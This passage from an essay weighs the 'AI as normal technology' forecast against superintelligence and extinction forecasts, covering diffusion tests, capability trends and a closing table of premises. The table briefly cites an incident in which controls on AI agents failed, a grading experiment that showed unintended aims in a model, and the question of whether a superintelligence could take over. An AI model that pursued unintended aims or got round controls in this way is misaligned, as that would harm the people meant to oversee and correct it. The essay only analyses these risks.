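Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for trying to make predictions that test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The evidence on persuasion already counts somewhat against them, but their prediction about geopolitical forecasting has held so far. The share of work done with AI should provide another test within a few years.

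A more decisive test would come if AI could do almost everything and the economy still changed slowly. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, according to The Business Times. If it can, and most offices still look much the same in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion in the hardest case for their view. They will have been wrong if most of those jobs are gone by 2030, and several years' worth of AI progress in a single year would also count heavily against them.

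### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" consisting of three claims about the next few years: AI will automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and separating these helps sort the disagreements. For example, a skeptic can agree that AI will do more and more AI research while doubting that this will bring ten years of progress in one year.

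Much of the recent evidence supports the direction. The length of software tasks that AI can complete successfully half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every three and a half months is almost 11-fold. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025, so their Brier score on that question was 0.95.

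In the newest example, a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which an unreleased Claude model had earlier failed to settle. Williams writes that others have independently verified the proof, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, also from November, calls the claim unverified.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible skepticism, the view that AI is improving fast but its effects will be slower, less even and less powerful than enthusiasts expect. One of his reasons is that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In his review of the book, Alexander argues that without this rule, governments would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never came, and that fear of overpopulation did lead to the forced sterilization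 of millions of people. But he also notes that commentators following the same rule called a pandemic "speculative" in early 2020, when COVID was already escaping containment.

Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he says skeptics must admit that it might be right and take that into account when society makes decisions. He thinks the strongest skeptical arguments concern only speed and scale, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion does. They also expect far more advanced AI, but think it will take longer to change the world and will leave people in charge.

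Williams's distinction helps Yudkowsky and Soares less than it may appear to, because none of the three claims is about what an AI would want or whether people would survive it. Speed affects the chance of survival mainly by changing how long developers have to prepare. If a superintelligence arrives in 2045 instead of 2030, they have 15 more years to learn how to control weaker systems and to find out whether those lessons apply to stronger ones.

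On the evidence up to November 2026, the main premises of the two forecasts stand as follows.

| Forecast | Premise | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Training can leave an AI with aims its developers didn't intend | Well supported | The July attack and Anthropic's grading experiment |
| Extinction | Those aims will be incompatible with human survival | Contested | Some unintended motives in current models are recognizably human |
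| Extinction | A superintelligence would defeat everyone who opposed it | Untested | Nobody knows how large a handicap it would face |
| Extinction | Lessons from weaker AIs won't carry over to the first one that could take over | Untested | Harms calls the similarity between them a hard call, but 95% confidence depends on it |
| Normal technology | Economic effects lag behind new abilities | Well supported | AI's share of work is small and GDP has barely moved |
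| Normal technology | The lag will last for decades | Contested | AI's share of work is rising, but the rate is uncertain |
| Normal technology | AI research itself will not accelerate sharply | Contested | METR found almost a doubling of pace at Anthropic on certain tests |
| Normal technology | Ordinary controls are enough for current agents | Contested | They failed in July, but people contained the damage |
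| Normal technology | Ordinary controls would be enough for AI far smarter than people | Untested | No such AI exists |
| Normal technology | Superintelligence is an incoherent idea | Contested | Systems can be better than others overall, even though abilities are uneven |
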